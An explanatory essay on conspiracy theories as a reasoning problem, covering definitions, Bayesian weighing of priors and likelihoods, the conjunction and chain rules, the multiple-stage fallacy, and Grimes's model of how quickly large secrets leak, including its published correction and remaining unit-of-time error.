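# Conspiracy theories as a reasoning failure: added claims, ad hoc excuses and the cost of secrecy

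## What a conspiracy theory claims and how to weigh it

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of a group secretly acting together. Well-known examples are that NASA staged the first moon landing, that Lee Harvey Oswald had accomplices in killing President Kennedy, and that the United States government conspired to let the attacks of 11 September 2001 succeed. Historians readily accept others, such as the theory that a group of Romans secretly plotted to murder Julius Caesar.

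Philosophers were late to study conspiracy theories. Karl Popper dismissed what he called the conspiracy theory of society in a few pages, arguing that few plots succeed because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Charles Pigden was the first to examine that argument critically, in 1995. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) then asked when anyone is entitled to believe a conspiracy theory, rather than whether any given theory is true. He modeled his approach on David Hume's argument about miracles, which could not show that no miracle had ever happened, only that nobody had good enough grounds to believe in one. Similarly, someone who guesses at a real plot without evidence may be right but is still not justified in being sure of it.

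So the charge against conspiracy theorists is that they reason badly, mostly about probability. To state it properly, we first need a definition of "conspiracy theory" that doesn't assume the charge is true, and then a little probability theory.

### What counts as a conspiracy theory

Most philosophers start from something like Keeley's definition: a conspiracy theory is a proposed explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a fairly small group acting in secret. M R. X. Dentith defines a conspiracy by a group, secrecy and a shared aim. The conspirators need not be all-powerful. Keeley thinks they hide because they are not, since other people would stop them if they worked in the open. The definition leaves open whether the explanation is true and whether the plot is wicked, so anyone who tells a friend about last week's surprise party has offered a conspiracy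 theory, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) notes.

Other definitions are stricter. David Coady also requires the explanation to conflict with the official account, the one the relevant public authorities and experts accept at the time. Some writers go further and build a defect into the term. Wikipedia's entry in July 2019 reserved it for explanations that invoke a plot by sinister and powerful people "when other explanations are more probable". In *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Cassam (2023) lists more defects, describing such theories as speculative, contrary to received wisdom, convoluted, mostly the work of amateurs, and immune to counterevidence.

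Watergate shows how the choice of definition matters. In June 1972 burglars broke into the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. The Nixon administration denied any involvement. Two reporters, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, suspected it was lying and investigated with help from an inside source. Recordings from the Oval Office eventually showed that President Nixon had conspired, and he resigned in 1974. On the neutral definition, the reporters had a conspiracy theory throughout, and it was true. On Coady's, it was a conspiracy theory only until the authorities accepted it. On a definition that builds in improbability, it was never one. That last definition would not have helped a newspaper reader in the autumn of 1972, who would have had to judge whether the theory was any good before knowing whether to call it a conspiracy theory.

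The official account of 9/11 is also a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense, because it holds that nineteen al-Qaeda operatives worked together in secret to fly hijacked airliners into buildings. People who call the attacks an inside job are therefore setting one conspiracy theory against another. Pigden welcomes this result and concludes that every politically and historically literate person believes a great many conspiracy theories. Cassam reports that opponents of the neutral definition take the same result as proof that it is wrong, since it counts the members of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that blamed al-Qaeda, as conspiracy theorists.

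Coady's condition would exempt the Commission's account, but it cannot settle what anyone should believe. As Boudry (2022) explains in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, the authorities are lying according to the inside-job theory, so faulting the theory for contradicting them assumes what is in dispute.

Ordinary speakers mostly use "conspiracy theory" as a put-down. Napolitano and Reuter (2021), in *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, asked fifty people to name three conditions that a conspiracy theory must meet. Between 66 and 74%, depending on who coded the replies, answered in evaluative terms such as "untrue", "far-fetched" or "crazy". Eleven mentioned a cover-up and only four a conspiracy. In another experiment, 163 people read a version of Watergate set in 1980s Argentina, with a break-in at a party's building, stolen documents, and a claim that the president had ordered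 the crime and tried to cover it up. Most readers called the claim a conspiracy theory if they learned that it was false, but not if they learned that it was true.

The experiment also varied whether most Argentinians now believed the claim, and Napolitano and Reuter report that this had no significant effect. That finding is uncertain because the F statistic they print (6.10) does not fit the p-value beside it (0.130) and would normally indicate a significant effect. Still, the effect of whether the claim was true was many times larger. The result also does not rule out Coady's definition, because majority belief is not quite the same as official endorsement.

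Defining conspiracy theories as failures of reasoning is fine in conversation, but it is no use for asking whether believing them is such a failure, because it assumes the answer. The neutral sense is better for that purpose, though it has a drawback. Boudry, who prefers a narrower sense, observes that if the term covers every real plot in history, no sensible person could reject conspiracy theories as a class. Generalists are suspicious of the whole class, while particularists would judge each theory separately. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, even call this dispute merely verbal as it stands.

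Keeley tried keeping the neutral definition and adding a checklist for the bad cases. The conspiracy theories that give the rest a bad name contradict an official account, attribute nefarious aims to the plotters, connect seemingly unrelated events and concern well-guarded secrets. They also rely on what Keeley calls errant data, facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that would contradict it if true. But Watergate has all five features, and so does the Iran-Contra affair, in which Oliver North and others secretly evaded Congress's ban on funding Nicaraguan rebels. Keeley concluded that no criterion fixed in advance separates warranted conspiracy theories from unwarranted ones.

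### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

Weighing a conspiracy theory against its rivals on the evidence involves two probabilities. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. People often confuse the two, and much of the argument about conspiracy theories depends on keeping them apart.

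Bayes' rule combines the two. Its handiest form uses odds, that is, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

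We can also look at the surprise party from the victim's side. Anna's birthday falls on a Saturday, and she wonders whether her friends are planning something. In her circle that happens for about one birthday in twenty, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Then three friends who usually have time for her all turn out to be busy that evening. If there is a party, the probability of this is high, say 0.8. If there is no party, all three may still happen to be busy, with a probability of perhaps 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, the posterior odds are 8 to 19, and the probability of a party is 8/27, or about 30%. That is about six times the prior probability, but Anna's suspicion is still more likely to be wrong than right.

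Now she asks one of the friends, who denies it. An innocent friend would certainly deny it, and a friend who was planning a party would deny it nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9, so the odds fall to 7.2 to 19 and the probability to a little over 27%. The denial is very slight evidence against a party. It could be evidence for one only if friends who were planning a party denied it more often than innocent friends do.

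The 0.8 is the probability of the excuses if there is a party, but it is easy to mistake it for the probability that there is a party. The same mistake makes an elaborate conspiracy theory look stronger than it is. Keeley points out that such theories always explain more than their rivals, because a suitable plot accounts for everything the official account explains and for the errant data as well. In Bayes' rule, this means they have high likelihoods. Their probability also depends on the prior, and opinions differ about how high that should be. Dentith thinks people usually set it too low because they underestimate how often conspiracies have happened.

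Errant data need the same care. In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Timothy McVeigh, whom a jury later convicted of the bombing, drove away in a car with no licence plates, and a state trooper stopped him little more than an hour after the blast. In a book questioning the official account, the writer Jim Keith stressed this detail and asked what bomber would be so careless. On a rival theory that Keeley describes, McVeigh was a fall guy for a federal agency that had lost track of a plot it was watching. But driving without plates is odd behaviour for nearly anyone, including a fall guy. The missing plates favour the rival theory only to the extent that they are less odd on that theory than on the official one, and that difference is surely much smaller than the oddity itself. Keeley adds that even the best possible theory should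 not fit all the available data, because some of the data are false.

We also need the conjunction rule: two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

### Auxiliary hypotheses and the discovery of Neptune

Very few hypotheses yield predictions by themselves. For example, the claim that the moon landing was a hoax implies nothing about what the photographs should look like without further assumptions about who took them and how skilled the fakers were. Assumptions that connect a central claim to observations are called auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, either the central claim or at least one auxiliary hypothesis must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem stressed this point in a passage quoted at the start of *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a study of how beliefs survive contrary evidence.

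The standard case is the orbit of Uranus. After discovering the planet in 1781, astronomers found that it strayed from the path they calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. The calculation also relied on an auxiliary assumption, that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, so either the law or the assumption was false. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept the law, gave up the assumption, and independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the irregularities. Le Verrier presented his predicted position to the French Academy on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle and his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest searched there on the night of 23 September and found the planet in less than an hour, according to the American Physical Society. The planet, Neptune, was 1 degree from its calculated position, as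 NASA's *175 Years Ago* records.

Someone who rejected Newton's theory in 1845 because of Uranus's orbit would have seemed strict about evidence but would have been wrong, because an undiscovered planet, Neptune, was pulling Uranus off its predicted path. Adding an assumption to rescue a theory is therefore not a mistake in itself, but the assumption may be false. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it did not. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

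An auxiliary hypothesis is ad hoc when somebody adopts it only to save a central claim from contrary evidence and it has no independent support. Experiments by Michelson and Morley had seemed to contradict the theory that light travels through a medium, the ether. The physicists FitzGerald and Lorentz responded by supposing that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce the observed result. Popper objected that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". Gershman uses the term more loosely, for any auxiliary with a low prior and a high likelihood, and so calls Neptune itself ad hoc. On the stricter definition, Neptune had some independent support even before Galle looked for it. The discovery of Uranus had already shown that the solar system could hold undiscovered planets, and the calculation picked out a patch of sky that anyone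 with a good telescope could check. Vulcan began with much the same support but lost it as the evidence came in, so whether a hypothesis is ad hoc can change with time.

Conspiracy theories need extra assumptions to explain away conflicting evidence more than most theories do. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, discuss the example of Watergate. The central claim, that there was a conspiracy behind the break-in, conflicted with denials by members of the administration if they were telling the truth. Assuming instead that the administration was running a cover-up saved the claim, and the Oval Office tapes later confirmed that assumption. Poth and Dolega compare the episode to the discovery of Neptune, but Keeley noticed that conspirators, unlike planets, hide. If a theory already includes people with the motive and means to plant false evidence, expecting some false evidence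 is not simply an excuse made up afterwards.

There are three competing views on how far that allowance extends. Critics argue that an elaborate conspiracy theory becomes less probable with every claim, excuse and accomplice added to it. Particularists answer that no general argument of this sort can replace examining the evidence for the particular theory. Poth and Dolega, building on Gershman, argue that protecting a conspiracy belief from contrary evidence can be rational.

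## Why each added claim lowers the probability

A detailed story about a plot tends to sound more convincing than a vague one, because names, dates and motives that fit together make each other easier to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Burdensome Details* that listeners should instead feel every added detail as a burden, because each is one more thing that could be false.

Yudkowsky's example is a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do it. Reasons to think that universes replicate don't support the claims about black holes or civilisations, though a listener who hears all the claims as one story may believe all of it. It is easy to make the same mistake with conspiracy theories. Proof that an agency lied about an event may suggest that it had something to hide, but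 doesn't show that it was hiding what the theory alleges.

### The chain rule

The conjunction rule fixes only the direction of the effect: a longer story cannot be more probable than a shorter one that it contains. The chain rule gives the size. The conditional probability P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), or roughly the share of the cases with A in which B is true as well. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

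P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

To add a third claim, C, we treat "A and B" as a single claim and repeat the step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each further claim multiplies the story's probability by one new factor, which is the claim's probability given all the earlier claims. No factor can exceed 1, so adding a claim never raises the story's probability.

Suppose an official plans a fraud that cannot work without five particular colleagues. The starting probability is the probability that the official made such a plan at all. If each colleague would join with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones had joined, the story keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%, of its starting probability. At 0.95 each, it keeps 77%. Larger plots lose more:

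| Chance that each person joins, given the earlier ones | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The number of people matters less than how much one person's involvement raises the probability of the next person's. Suppose five colleagues each have a 5% chance, considered alone, of being involved in a fraud. If their involvement were independent, the probability that all five are involved would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But if one of them is the head of the office and picks loyal subordinates, each of the other four might be 95% likely to be involved if the head is. The probability would then be 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%, which is about 130,000 times higher.

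Real conspirators choose their accomplices, and a chain of command or a shared motive can bring the probability of each later claim, given the earlier ones, close to 1. That probability is low when the theory includes people who have no tie to the plotters or who have a reason to expose them. 1000-Word Philosophy describes a newspaper whose articles contradict a conspiracy theory, so the theorist adds its staff to the plot. If the paper has spent years attacking the government, learning that ministers are guilty barely raises the chance that its editor is helping them.

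Yudkowsky suggests using logarithms to combine the probabilities of claims. A claim with a probability of one half has an "absurdity" of 1 bit, and a claim with a probability of one sixteenth has 4 bits. The bits can be added only if the second probability already takes the first claim as given. The total is then 5 bits, a probability of 1 in 32. People tend to average instead, so that a plausible detail makes up for an implausible one, and psychologists have found such conjunction errors in many experiments.

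### Accomplices the plot needs and details it can do without

In some versions of the moon-landing hoax theory, the director Stanley Kubrick helped film the fake, and his film *The Shining* is a coded confession. Each detail makes the story that includes it less probable, but doesn't lower the probability that NASA faked the landing, because someone else could have filmed it. A critic who shows that Kubrick was busy elsewhere refutes one version of the theory but barely changes the probability of a hoax.

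Adding a claim does not lower a theory's probability if the theory already implies that claim. If NASA faked the moon landing, the astronauts who said they had walked on the moon were lying. P(astronauts lied | hoax) is therefore 1, and adding "and the astronauts lied" to the theory leaves its probability unchanged. The hoax cannot be more probable than the astronauts' lying, and any estimate of its probability should already reflect that. Someone who makes the estimate by imagining a film studio and a few senior officials, and only later thinks of the astronauts, has probably set it too high.

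Critics can make the reverse mistake and count the difficulty of recruiting accomplices twice. If a critic bases the starting probability on how often plots of this size have happened, that figure already reflects the difficulty. Multiplying it by 0.8 for each accomplice would count the difficulty again.

A plot may also need a job done without needing a particular person to do it. If it needs a forger and only one is available, who would agree with probability 0.5, that requirement halves its probability. With three forgers available, each as willing and each deciding independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 0.875. (Asking around has its own risk, since anyone who refuses may talk.)

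A critic also cannot find this loss of probability by counting a theory's sentences. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) illustrates this with the Bielefeld conspiracy, a mock theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. A believer must assume that people in general lie less than 1% of the time, and also that everyone who supposedly lived in Bielefeld lies constantly. But the believer can make the theory look as concise as the ordinary view by inventing a term, "Ξ-people", for everybody except those supposed residents, and then assuming only that Ξ-people lie less than 1% of the time.

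The paper's conclusion that probability alone cannot dismiss such theories goes too far for the conjunction argument. The new word shortens the theory but does not change what has to be true for Bielefeld not to exist, and all those residents must still be lying. The trick does show that a theory is not more probable just because it can be stated briefly. The chain rule also cannot settle where anyone's starting probabilities should come from.

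### One particular plot, or some plot or other

The claim that there was a conspiracy to kill Kennedy is much broader than any particular account of who was in it. In *Towards a conceptual framework for conspiracy theory theories*, Pfeifer (2023) makes a similar distinction between the highly abstract claim that a conspiracy was involved in Caesar's death and theories of the murder, which also make claims about the particular episodes that led up to it.

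The probability of the broad claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the specific stories that would make it true, if no two of them can both be true. Suppose there are ten such stories about an assassination, each with a probability of 1%. Then the probability that there was some conspiracy is 10%. If investigators conclusively refute one story, the probability of the broad claim falls only to 9.1%. A believer who still suspects a plot after a favourite theory is refuted is therefore not necessarily being stubborn. Evidence against something that all ten stories need, such as a second gunman, would lower the probability of the broad claim much more.

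Conversely, proof that there was some conspiracy would not establish any one of the stories. In this example it would raise the probability of each from 1% to 10%, so a believer who then picked one would still probably be wrong.

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer and a critic of Vladimir Putin, died in London in 2006 after drinking tea laced with polonium-210, a rare and very expensive radioactive poison. Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, argues that a conspiracy was all but certain, since somebody must have planned the poisoning in secret. The dispute was over who had conspired. A British public inquiry blamed Russia's security service and thought that Putin had probably approved the killing. On a rival theory, Russian dissidents killed Litvinenko in a way that would incriminate Putin. The conjunction rule cannot decide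 between these two theories, because neither includes all of the other's claims.

The prior and the likelihood used to judge a conspiracy theory must be for the same claim. Suppose that one of the ten assassination stories fits the evidence very well, with a likelihood of 0.9, and the other nine fit it badly, at 0.1 each. The broad claim that one of the ten is true has a prior of 10%, and its likelihood is the average over the stories, weighted by their priors, which is 0.18. A believer might defend the 10% by pointing out that a conspiracy could have happened in many ways, and then use the 0.9 from a single story for how well "the conspiracy theory" explains the evidence. This makes the case for a conspiracy look five times as strong as it is.

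Some theorists give hardly any detail, which avoids the loss of probability that comes with each added claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Steve Clarke calls the claim that explosives brought down the World Trade Center a proto-theory, too undeveloped to count as a theory. Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum describe a "new conspiracism" that replaces explanation with insinuation. Such claims have few parts that could be false, but they also give little reason to expect one piece of evidence rather than another, so the evidence can do little to support them.

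### Official accounts are detailed too

The argument so far seems to count against true accounts too. The official account of 9/11 names nineteen hijackers. If each name had a probability of 0.8 given the names before it, adding all nineteen would reduce the account's probability to 1.4% of its starting value. Even at 0.95 each, it would fall to 38%. Any true history, told in enough detail, was very improbable in advance. When people call conspiracy theories unlikely, Dentith asks what they are comparing them with.

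Given this objection, a critic can't conclude that a theory is false just because it has many parts. The critic has to compare the rival theories on the same evidence. Bayes' rule works for two rivals as it does for a hypothesis and its denial. The critic multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood and compares the products.

Suppose that H₁ is an elaborate conspiracy theory with a prior of 0.001. It accounts for nearly every oddity in the record, so its likelihood is 0.9. H₂ is a plainer account with a prior of 0.1, but it leaves many oddities unexplained, so its likelihood is only 0.2. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0009 for H₁ and 0.02 for H₂, so H₂ is still about 22 times as probable after considering the evidence. The evidence is 4.5 times as probable under the conspiracy theory, but that does not make up for a prior 100 times lower.

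The philosopher Peter Lipton would have called H₁ a lovely explanation. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is likely but not lovely. In a later book, which Dentith quotes, Lipton used conspiracy theories as the opposite case, since they tie many apparent coincidences to a single source but may still be very unlikely.

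Dentith answers that nobody has shown them to be unlikely, except by defining them that way. In the example, H₁ would come out slightly ahead if its prior were 0.03 instead of 0.001. The chain rule gives a reason for a low prior when a theory needs many people whose involvement would be unexpected, but no reason to choose 0.001 over 0.03.

Evidence can also offset the drop in probability that a detail causes. Anna had put the probability that her friends are planning a surprise party at a little over 27%. Suppose she now suspects, more specifically, that the party will be at Ben's flat. Ben is one of ten friends who might host it, so the probability of this is under 3%. Then she sees a van delivering thirty folding chairs to Ben's building. If the party is at Ben's, the probability of seeing this is perhaps 0.5. If the party is somewhere else, or there is no party, the probability is 0.01.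 Bayes' rule now gives about 59% for a party at Ben's and 69% for a party anywhere.

The detailed story has gone from very unlikely to more likely than not, but it is still less probable than the vague one. No evidence can reverse that order. The chairs made "a party at Ben's" far more probable than its real rivals, "a party somewhere else" and "no party". If a detail has a probability of 0.1 given the rest of the story, the odds against it are 9 to 1. The evidence must then be more than nine times as probable with the detail as without it before the detail is more likely true than false.

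The nineteen names in the official account of 9/11 meet that condition because investigators could check them against airline records. Precise predictions can also meet it. Lipton mentions the view that precision is a virtue because a precise prediction is improbable beforehand and so gives stronger support if it comes true. Astronomers found Neptune 1 degree from its calculated position. The planets stay close to a single circle around the sky, and a random guess along that circle would land within a degree about one time in 180. An astronomer who strongly doubted the calculation could therefore have had good reason to accept it once Neptune was found.

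In many conspiracy theories, no such evidence supports the added parts. 1000-Word Philosophy gives the example of Pizzagate, the theory that a child-trafficking ring was using a pizza restaurant. The theory adds a trafficking ring to the ordinary explanation of why children were in the restaurant, which is presumably that they came for pizza. By the conjunction rule, it cannot be more probable that the children came for pizza and there was a ring than that they came for pizza. That alone does not refute the theory, because people who reject Pizzagate also add a claim, that there was no ring. The question is then whether there was a ring, given that the children came for pizza. Their presence is no evidence for one, since it is just as probable without a ring.

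### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nine years after *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warned against a misuse of the same arithmetic. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Silver divided the contest into six stages, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the convention, and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%.

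By March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump later won the nomination.

Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three mistakes in it. First, people use the wrong probabilities. The chance of passing the fifth stage should be the chance for a candidate who has already won four and is clearly stronger than anyone had thought. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. Second, people overlook other routes to the same result. Third, they avoid probabilities near 1, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

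Silver later came to think that 2% was too low, though Trump's victory does not by itself show this, since things with a 2% chance do happen. Morris (2016) reports that Silver published a long post-mortem on the forecast, and *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) mentions his later view that the starting figure should have been 10 to 12%. A modest change to each stage would have been enough. Using 69% instead of 50% gives a product of 11%, about seven times the product at 50%.

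Pfeifer works out how far off an estimate can be when it overlooks other ways an outcome could come about. Suppose I take the six o'clock train with probability 0.7 and, if I take it, I am home by seven with probability 0.8. The product, 0.56, is the probability that I take the train and am home by seven. The probability that I am home by seven could be anything from 0.56 to 0.86, because I might get a lift if I don't take the train.

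All three mistakes are easy to make about plots. A sceptic in the autumn of 1972 could have divided the Watergate theory into six stages: somebody sent the burglars, that person worked for Nixon's campaign, White House staff found out, they arranged payments for silence, the president joined the cover-up, and he recorded himself doing it. If each stage is given a probability of one half, the whole theory gets 1.6%, yet every part of it was true. The later stages deserved far more than one half given the earlier ones, since a president is quite likely to know about a cover-up if his White House is already paying for silence. The recordings turned out to be how the truth emerged, but they should not have counted as a stage, because Nixon could have conspired without them.

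Yudkowsky advises never reasoning in stages like this. Jeff Kaufman thought that this went too far. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) points out that every probability in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, and that there was only one realistic route to success. He concedes that a first version was too pessimistic, because its categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he argues that the method makes people think through steps they would otherwise skip. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will get through a series of steps to a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the total.

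Kaufman is right about the mathematics, since the chain rule is a theorem. Van Gelder (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may also help explain the opposite error, in which people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events when they should. But while a business can measure how many customers drop out at each step, nobody has comparable figures for how often a deputy minister joins a plot that the minister has already joined. For a plot of twenty people, a probability of 0.8 per person leaves 1% of the starting probability, while 0.95 leaves 36%. A critic who doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth should give the whole range.

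Believers can misuse the same tendency towards middling probabilities by adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Kaufman notes that someone might give a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China, which is consistent only if the two wars would always happen together. Thirty rival theories about the Kennedy assassination, at a modest-sounding 5% each, add up to a 150% chance of a conspiracy.

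## Why large secrets are expected to leak

Each accomplice in a supposed plot must also have kept the secret for as long as it has supposedly lasted. This gives critics of large conspiracy theories a second objection to each extra person, usually phrased as "someone would have talked". Keeley used it against the theory that a federal agency was involved in the Oklahoma City bombing. He could not believe that all the agency's agents in Oklahoma had kept the secret, even from lovers and relatives.

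Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that Keeley was only expressing his own incredulity. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, had tried to give a stronger argument by calculating how long a given number of people could be expected to keep a secret. The press covered the result widely, and within days readers found a mistake in the mathematics. The mistake matters less than the uncertainty about how often people leak and how many people would have to know the secret.

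### A leak rate and a head count

The leak rate, p, is the chance that any one of the N people who know the secret reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes assumes that people leak independently and that a single leak exposes the plot, though often it does not. He leaves out discovery by outsiders, which could only bring exposure sooner.

One person stays silent through a year with probability 1 − p, so all N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one leak during the year is therefore

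φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the plot's hazard, meaning the rate at which a secret that is still safe comes out. With a constant hazard, the chance of exposure by time t is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−tφ)

where e is about 2.718. Statisticians use the same formula for other events that happen at random but at a steady average rate, such as cars arriving at a traffic light.

For the moon-landing hoax, Grimes sets N at 411,000, NASA's peak employment in 1965, and p at 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, about 1 in 250,000. The chance that all 411,000 stay silent for a year is then 0.186, so φ is 0.814. The chance of exposure reaches 95% when e^(−tφ) = 0.05, at t = ln 20 / φ, or 3.68 years.

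### Estimating the leak rate from three exposed secrets

Nobody can observe p directly, so Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis study, and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. Setting L to 0.5 gives φ = ln 2 / t, and solving for p gives

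p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate p, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Grimes deliberately used head counts that are too high. The 30,000 are the NSA's entire staff, and the 6,700 are the present-day officers of the whole US Public Health Service, though only one small division ran the study. Overcounting lowers the estimated chance that any one person leaks, which makes secrets look easier to keep. Grimes then used only the lowest of the three rates, which is one-sixtieth of the highest.

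Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the head counts guesswork and says that three cases, all from American institutions, are very few to generalise from. He also argues that ordinary people must leak secrets more often than the estimated rate, since gossip is common enough to have its own word.

The durations are a matter of judgement too. Grimes dates the FBI secret from 1992, when one of the laboratory's scientists began complaining to his superiors. Counting from the laboratory's founding, 66 years before the exposure, would give a rate of 2.11 × 10⁻⁵, about a twelfth of the one in the table. He dates Tuskegee from 1947 because, he argues, the study became unethical only when doctors withheld penicillin. Hagen objects that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, and that the calculation should use how long they kept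 the secret, regardless of when it became wrong. He is right, but the change makes less difference than he suggests. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the rate to 2.61 × 10⁻⁶, and the moon hoax then takes 4.55 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure instead of 3.68.

A more serious weakness is the assumption of an even chance of exposure. Grimes describes his figures as lower bounds, but a secret can come out early through bad luck, so the true values could be lower. If PRISM had only a 10% chance of exposure within its six years, p would be 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a seventh of his lowest estimate. Even at that rate, a secret shared by 411,000 people would have a 95% chance of coming out within 14 years.

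### How long the alleged plots should have lasted

With the lowest leak rate, Grimes gets these times for four alleged plots:

| Alleged plot | People counted | Time to a 95% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Faked moon landing | 411,000 | 3.68 years |
| Climate fraud, published climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.77 years |
| Climate fraud, with scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.70 years |
| Vaccine cover-up, two health agencies only | 22,000 | 34.78 years |
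| Vaccine cover-up, with drug companies | 736,000 | 3.15 years |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.17 years |

The two agencies are the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The cancer figure is the total number of employees at eight drug companies.

Grimes also calculated how many people a plot can involve if its chance of exposure is to stay below 5%. The limit is 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years, 502 for 25 years and 125 for a century. (His table has 2,531 for five years, but the formula gives 2,521, the figure in his text.)

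All these limits come to roughly 12,500 person-years, because at low leak rates a secret kept by a hundred people for one year is about as likely to leak as a secret kept by one person for a hundred years. At the FBI laboratory's leak rate, the limit falls to about 210 person-years, enough for four people to keep a secret for 50 years.

### The published correction

Some plots need no upkeep after the event, so the number of people who could talk falls as they die. Grimes put this falling number directly into his formula. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret and their number halves every ten years. With p at 5 × 10⁻⁶, his curve for the chance that the secret has come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell.

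The chance that a secret has leaked cannot fall over time, because a secret that is out stays out. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment posted on the journal's website three days after publication, compared the curves to dead patients coming back to life. Robbins worked out that the curves' value for year ten, when 2,500 people were left, was the chance of exposure for a plot that had only 2,500 members from the start.

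The right method is to add up the hazard as it changes:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

Here exp(x) means e^x. Grimes (2016) adopted this formula in *Correction*, five weeks after the original article. In the example, the chance of exposure now keeps rising until it levels off at about 30%. The correction did not change the results for plots of constant size, on which Grimes based his conclusions. Robbins accepts that, but thinks the remaining model is a textbook probability curve with improbable assumptions.

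Conspirators might kill accomplices to reduce the risk of a leak. Grimes doubts that this would work, because the survivors would panic. He considers a case in which each survivor's leak rate rises as fast as the number of survivors falls. The product of the two then stays constant, so the killings leave the risk of exposure at any given time almost unchanged.

### A mistake about units of time

The correction left another mistake in place, which a footnote in Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' website, had already identified. Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N as the hazard, but this is the probability of at least one leak in a year. It cannot exceed 1, whereas a hazard can, because several leaks may be expected in a year. The hazard should be the expected number of leaks, Np, which for the moon hoax is 1.68, while Grimes uses 0.81.

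The model's estimate changes with the unit of time, even when the underlying risk of a leak stays the same. Suppose ten friends are planning a surprise party for Anna, and each has a 5% chance per day of letting it slip. The chance that nobody does so for a week is 0.95⁷⁰, or 2.8%. The model uses φ, the chance that at least one friend lets it slip in one unit of time. With a day as the unit, φ is 0.40 and the chance of a week's silence is e^(−7 × 0.40), or 6%. With a week as the unit, φ is 0.97 and the chance is e^(−0.97), or 38%.

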